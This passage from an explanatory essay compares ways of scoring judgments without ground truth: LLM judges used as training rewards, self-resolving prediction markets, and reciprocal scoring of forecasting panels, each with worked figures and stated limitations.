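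Every list of criteria leaves something out. An essay can contain only true sentences and still mislead through what it omits, or satisfy every item on the list and still say nothing new. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Sorting the strengths and weaknesses they noticed in the AI reviews took 22 categories. If people disagree about the standard, splitting the output only moves their disagreement to the choice of criteria and weights.

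### Scoring a judgment by its later usefulness

Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured how useful judgments were for training. They trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models' answers.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores from 0 to 10 trained better models than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the scores were less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked that judge's accuracy. This is probably because the training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing if they all receive the same reward. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs of answers are tied. Finer scores produce fewer ties, even if some of the scores are wrong.

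Judgments also helped models that received no further training. When a judge chose the best of four answers, the chosen answer scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and the gain rose to 17.2 points with forty answers. Judgments helped less reliably when used to guide an answer as the model wrote it. On one set of science questions, this guidance lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.1 to 40.5 in the worst case, and even the most extensive search left it slightly below 55.1.

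Usefulness is a good standard when someone can check the result of the later task. For example, advice on faulty code is useful if the repaired code passes its tests. In this study, however, the later task was another open-ended question, which GPT-OSS-120B graded against a list of criteria. That model also helped produce the reference labels for measuring accuracy, and it belongs to the same family as one of the judges. The gains therefore show that one judge can help a model score higher with another, but not that a patient would receive better advice. The method also can't score work that has no later use, such as an essay that people read for its own sake.

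### Prediction markets that settle themselves

When the true outcome of a forecast is unavailable, a later and better-informed forecast can take its place. In a market proposed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the final forecast gives "yes" a probability of r, a forecaster who moved the market from p to q earns

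r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster raises the probability from 50% to 70%, and the final forecast is 80%. The forecaster is paid 0.8 ln(1.4) + 0.2 ln(0.6), or 0.17. If the final forecast is 50%, the forecaster loses 0.09 for the same change. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters who all report the same number get zero.

A forecaster might still exaggerate, because the final forecaster sees the report and may believe it, and confident forecasts that agree earn more than uncertain ones. The market therefore pays the last k forecasters a flat fee, so that the final forecaster has seen plenty of information that arrived after any scored report.

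The number of later reports needed depends on how much each forecaster knows. Suppose each has one private clue about a yes/no question, and the clue is right 80% of the time. The bound that Srinivasan and colleagues prove then implies that 21 later reports are enough to stop a false report from pulling the expected final forecast more than one percentage point away from what the forecaster really believes. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a contest between a dozen models would not provide even 21.

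Honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough reports, forecasters start with the same beliefs, and their clues are independent given the true outcome. Models trained on similar data are unlikely to meet the last condition. If they all overestimate a risk, the final forecast will too, and the market rewards forecasters for moving toward that forecast. A forecaster who recognized the error and lowered the probability from 70% to 40% would lose 0.31 if the final forecast was 80%. The market also has an equilibrium in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no".

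Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call for tests of the design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains why one apparent success for this kind of market is not evidence for it. A prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate correctly predicted 75% of the results, and its organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had believed that the market would pay according to the real results, so they had the usual incentive to predict them. The review also argues that if traders knew an ordinary market would pay at its own final price, it would be a bubble with no underlying value.

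### Predicting another panel's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) score forecasters against another group's forecasts instead of the true outcome. They divide people with good forecasting records into two separate panels and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. Someone who expects the other panel to research the question carefully should do the same, because their best guess at the truth is then also their best guess at that median.

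Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may also settle on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is an equilibrium, because a forecaster who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. The paper shows that the lazy equilibria disappear if one forecaster is known to always work hard, as long as everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

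The method also discourages forecasters from using private information. To score well, someone who has read an important article in a language that few others know should ignore it if the other panel is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large panels that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 60%. Fifty copies of the same model would be no more likely than one to find the article if they all searched in the same way.

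In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as the number of COVID-19 cases or the price of oil at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win a bonus for matching the real outcomes, the second for matching a panel of expert forecasters, and the third by a random draw. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for predicting reality, −0.52 for predicting the experts and −0.34 for the random draw. Predicting the experts worked about as well as predicting reality, and both worked better than no incentive to be accurate. On a second measure, which also covered how people expressed their uncertainty, predicting reality worked slightly better than predicting the experts.

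A second study, from August 2020, shows that agreement between panels proves little. Two panels of about a dozen expert forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, although the panels had no contact. But the forecasters' median estimate of total deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and the count was nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

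The policy rankings could still be right, because a forecaster can underestimate a pandemic and yet know which measures work best against it. Later research supports the low rankings for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy, but Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their study was stricter than most that American states adopted. Nobody can fully check the rankings, because the United States never tried the alternatives.

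*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. An essay contest could similarly pay graders to predict another panel's ratings. This would reward graders for knowing what the other panel values, so even a grader who recognized the merit of an original argument would give it a low score if most readers initially disliked it. If both panels consisted of models like those Zhou and colleagues tested, they might also predict each other's answers closely on subjects neither knew anything about.
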